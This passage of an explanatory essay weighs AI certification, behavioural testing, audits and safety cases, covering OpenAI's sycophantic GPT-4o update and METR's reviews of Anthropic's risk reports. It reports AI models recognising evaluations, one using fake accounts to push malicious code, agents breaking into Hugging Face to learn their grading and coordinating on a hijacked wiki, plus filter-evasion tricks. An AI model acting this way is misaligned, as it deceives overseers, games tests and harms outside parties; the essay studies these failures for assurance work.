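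These authorities reacted to what Grok had produced, relying mostly on laws about online content and privacy. xAI's framework gave the company no safe harbour under those laws. That counts against the fourth claim, at least when the harm is public and shocking. A regulator with no scandal to investigate may still be satisfied with a well-written document.

### Why a list of failures can mislead

We hear about these products because something went wrong. If a certification auditor persuades our insurer to try hostile prompts, and the developer then finds and fixes a false promise of cover before launch, no journalist will write about it. We are equally unlikely to hear about a company that dropped a test to prepare for an audit and was lucky enough to avoid a failure.

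Uneven press coverage can make a useful certificate look harmful. Suppose certification halves the risk of serious failure, so that in one year 20 of 1,000 certified AI products fail badly, compared with 40 of 1,000 similar uncertified ones. Certified products tend to come from well-known companies, so the press might report half of their failures but only a tenth of the others. Readers would then hear about 10 failures of certified products and 4 of uncertified ones. More than 70% of the reported failures would involve certified products, even though those products fail half as often.

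With other numbers, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Large companies can sometimes keep a failure quiet, while a small start-up's mistake may spread across social media within hours. We can't work out the effect of certification from a list of failures, however long, without knowing how many products there are and how many failures go unreported.

A few cases are enough to refute the claim that certification guarantees a safe product. Copilot was certified and still had a critical behavioural flaw. Before that, PIP's breast implants had departed badly from what the company's audited quality system suggested. Testing doesn't guarantee safety either, since OpenAI tested its April 2025 update before release and still had to withdraw it for sycophancy. These failures don't show that certification or testing makes products worse.

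Cases with good enough records can also show how something happens. To show crowding out at a single company, an investigator would need something like a plan for a red-team exercise, a message moving the testers to audit preparation, and proof that nobody ran the exercise later. The evidence would be very strong if the exercise would also have exposed the fault that harmed people. Even then, it would show that crowding out can happen, but not how often it does.

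Wang's account of the October attack is almost this detailed, with a date for the exposed key and an admission that nobody cancelled it. It lacks only a record of what the staff were doing instead. Other companies could publish that record when they explain a failure, and regulators could demand it when they investigate one. Certification bodies could collect the missing successes by recording each time an auditor's question led a client to run a new test, and what the test found.

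## What can testing not show, and can one scheme require both?

A behavioural test can prove that a product misbehaves, but a clean result covers only the inputs and version tested. Neither result shows whether the company would act on evidence of a problem. Some schemes therefore combine tests with checks on the organisation, but few AI companies use them yet, and the company being examined usually pays the examiner or controls what the examiner can see.

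### Untried inputs and weak attempts

Suppose the developer of the claims chatbot sends it 2,000 hostile prompts and none of them works. As with the staged break-ins above, we could then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below a certain limit, here about 0.15%. But that limit applies only to prompts like the ones the developer tried.

A small change in a prompt's wording can affect a model's accuracy. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark in which language models handled a false statement well when another person believed it, but badly when the user did. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Policyholders often write this way ("I believe my policy covers floods"), while a tester may only ask whether the policy covers floods.

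Some failures are also too rare for a test to find. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not predict rates below about one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each of them sent only one message a week, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 2,500 times a week.

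Tests of ordinary use don't reliably show how a model behaves under attack. The benchmark AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades models on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". A second version adds jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety measures. Stanford HAI reports that most models scored "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but nearly every one did worse under jailbreak attempts, some by a full grade or more. The jailbreak version was a beta that identified models only by number, so a buyer couldn't look up a particular product. A developer could truthfully record a "Very Good" grade in its file without having tested the model against jailbreaks.

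The result of an attack also depends on the attacker's skill. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites research in which tricks such as invisible characters and lookalike letters got past widely used filters up to 100% of the time. A tester who didn't know these tricks might have judged the same filters effective.

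For the same reason, testers can underestimate what a model can do. *Evals narrow and wide* (2025) gives an older example, in which OpenAI's later rounds of training raised GPT-4's score on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. This sort of training is usually tiny compared with the original training and mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Anyone who tested GPT-4 without the later training would have concluded that the model was much less capable.

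A test can also miss a fault by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured, and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. If a certain trick works on the claims chatbot one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of missing the fault. After 30 tries, that chance falls to about 4% (0.9³⁰).

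### Models that recognise a test

More test conversations won't help if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.01% of those that look like tests. A tester who runs 2,000 test-like conversations will probably see no harmful replies, and will put the rate below 0.15%. Running 20,000 would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the 1% rate in ordinary conversations.

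This problem is already causing disagreements about real results. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they were more likely to recognise the evaluation. The test results fit both explanations, but only the first would mean that the newer models are safer for customers to use.

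A model can also cheat on a test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents did this to find out how they were being graded. A score means little if the model has seen the grading criteria. In this case, the test also harmed an outside company.

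### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

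OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of the update generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the measurements over these impressions and released the update.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's many tests measured it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work hadn't become part of the release process.

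The user trial may even have hidden the problem. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. A model trained to please people will tend to do well on such a test, however many people take part. Each change had also looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they caused the problem.

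OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, promised to improve its other evaluations, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a launch. Its most important change was a commitment to block launches over problems such as invented answers and deception, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had used results on these other problems mainly to track progress.

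Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was that OpenAI trusted automated tests and user trials over its expert testers. That seems right, but it is easier to say afterwards. Expert testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that held back an update for every such doubt would release very little. A written rule can at least set in advance how much weight these doubts get and make somebody accountable for ignoring them.

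### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published two long reports in 2026 arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. One limitation it listed is that its models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed.

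Three researchers at METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. That is reassuring about July's models, but the reason gets weaker as models become more capable. It also relies on tests of ability, and a model looks safer than it is if the tester doesn't try hard enough to bring out what it can do.

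Jurkovic and colleagues rated the argument much lower than its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

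The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. This power doesn't seem to have softened the criticism in this case, though readers cannot check the unpublished examples.

This wasn't the first time METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and too coarse to support much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own behavioural tests of the model, so outside testing helped support a conclusion that Anthropic's document hadn't established.

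### What only the organisation's records can show

A product's answers don't show testers who can stop its release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal evaluations found significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) describes this as the model crossing a "critical" threshold. For a test to lead to a pause, somebody must have set the threshold beforehand, seen the result and had the authority to act on it. An auditor can check all three by reading the rules and asking for a past case in which somebody applied them.

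A test can't show whether a company reports its incidents either. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it. Retesting the agents wouldn't have revealed the delay, but dated internal messages could.

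Customers may also get a different version from the one that was tested. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, so a yearly test would have missed most of them. An auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model file with that of the file in use. But OpenAI's emergency fix to the sycophantic update changed only the model's instructions, so the fingerprint would have stayed the same while the behaviour changed. For the claims chatbot, the record of what was tested would have to include its instructions and the policy documents it searches as well as the underlying model.

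Records of training can also affect how far we should trust a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including exposing models' written reasoning to quite a lot of "grading pressure". Testers often read that reasoning to find out why a model did something. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, harmless-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence. A tester would have no way of knowing about this pressure without information from the company.

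### Four ways to combine them

Each of these schemes covers at least some of what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the examining | How often | Uptake in AI | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product certification | Samples of the product, against a pass mark | A laboratory and certification body, paid by the maker | Once per version, sometimes with later checks | Mostly narrow products | Updates make the certificate out of date |
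| AIUC-1 | An AI agent under attack, and the company's controls | Testers and an auditor, paid by the company | Tests every quarter, a new certificate every year | Small so far | Payment, and AIUC's interest in selling insurance |
| Frontier AI auditing | Models, safety decisions and internal use | Outside auditors with access to private information | From a single audit to continuous checks | Pilots at a few large developers | Access, and the company's control over publication |
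| Safety case | An argument that the system is safe enough, with its evidence | The company writes it and a reviewer or regulator challenges it | Periodically or after major changes | A few large developers | The writer wants to reach the conclusion |

Product certification is the most direct alternative to certifying a management system. The certification body has a sample tested against fixed requirements, and the certificate applies to that product. Stricter schemes also inspect the factory and later test samples bought in shops, so they cover both the product and the organisation.

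Product certification works for AI when the task is narrow. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, certifies fingerprint and face recognition. Accredited laboratories check that a system accepts the wrong person no more than about once in 10,000 attempts, and try to fool it with fakes. No widely used product certificate appears to exist for general-purpose chatbots, partly because there is no agreement on what they must get right. A laboratory could certify that the claims chatbot resists a common set of tricks, but the certificate would cover only one version, and a small developer might not be able to afford a new one after every update.

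AIUC-1 repeats its tests to try to keep up with changing products. It applies to AI agents and covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Testers attack the agent at least once a quarter, for example by trying to make it leak data or invent answers, and an outside auditor checks the company's controls. The certificate lasts a year. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is an early holder. The scheme dates only from 2025 and has far fewer users than the older security standards. An agent that changes every two weeks will still go through about six versions between quarterly tests.

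The company seeking the certificate pays for it, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC, which wrote the standard, also arranges insurance for certified agents. An insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has good reason to want hard tests, but AIUC also earns more if more companies pass. After some years, claims records would help to settle which incentive affects the tests more, if insurers published how often certified agents failed and how much the failures cost.

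The 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four assurance levels for companies that build the most advanced models. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems over a limited period and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. In the proposal, the first level is a starting point for all these companies, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The upper levels need techniques that researchers haven't fully developed.

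The nearest thing in practice is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, which a test of a public product would miss. METR concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks like a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model when it goes on sale.

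Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have begun using the employee-like access mentioned above, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still remove confidential details. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. By contrast, the companies in the spring pilot had redacted almost nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. Deeper access may therefore improve auditors' conclusions while making them harder for the public to check.

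Even with redactions, the auditors can publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that this amounts to oversight. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. A financial auditor with such ties might have to step aside. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic.

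A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The insurer might argue that the claims chatbot's false promises of cover rarely cause harm because the chatbot seldom makes them, claims handlers catch most of those it makes, and customers get the version the developer tested. A behavioural test supports the first claim, but the second needs a test of the handlers and the third needs release records.

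Setting out the argument this way can expose weak points. Suppose the chatbot wrongly promises cover in 1% of conversations and handlers catch 90% of those mistakes when a claim comes in. The insurer might conclude that only 0.1% of conversations lead to a wrong payment. But handlers may be worst at catching the most convincing mistakes, and a later correction doesn't help a policyholder who has already paid a plumber because of the chatbot's promise. A reviewer who reads the argument can raise both objections, which would be difficult with a risk register that gives only a "low" rating.

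Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. AI safety cases are mostly voluntary. Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, and the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came with an internal review and a review by METR.

A safety case can also become the kind of paperwork it was meant to improve on. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" instead, to encourage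 writers to look for dangers. The insurer could also pay somebody to write a case that its chatbot is unsafe.
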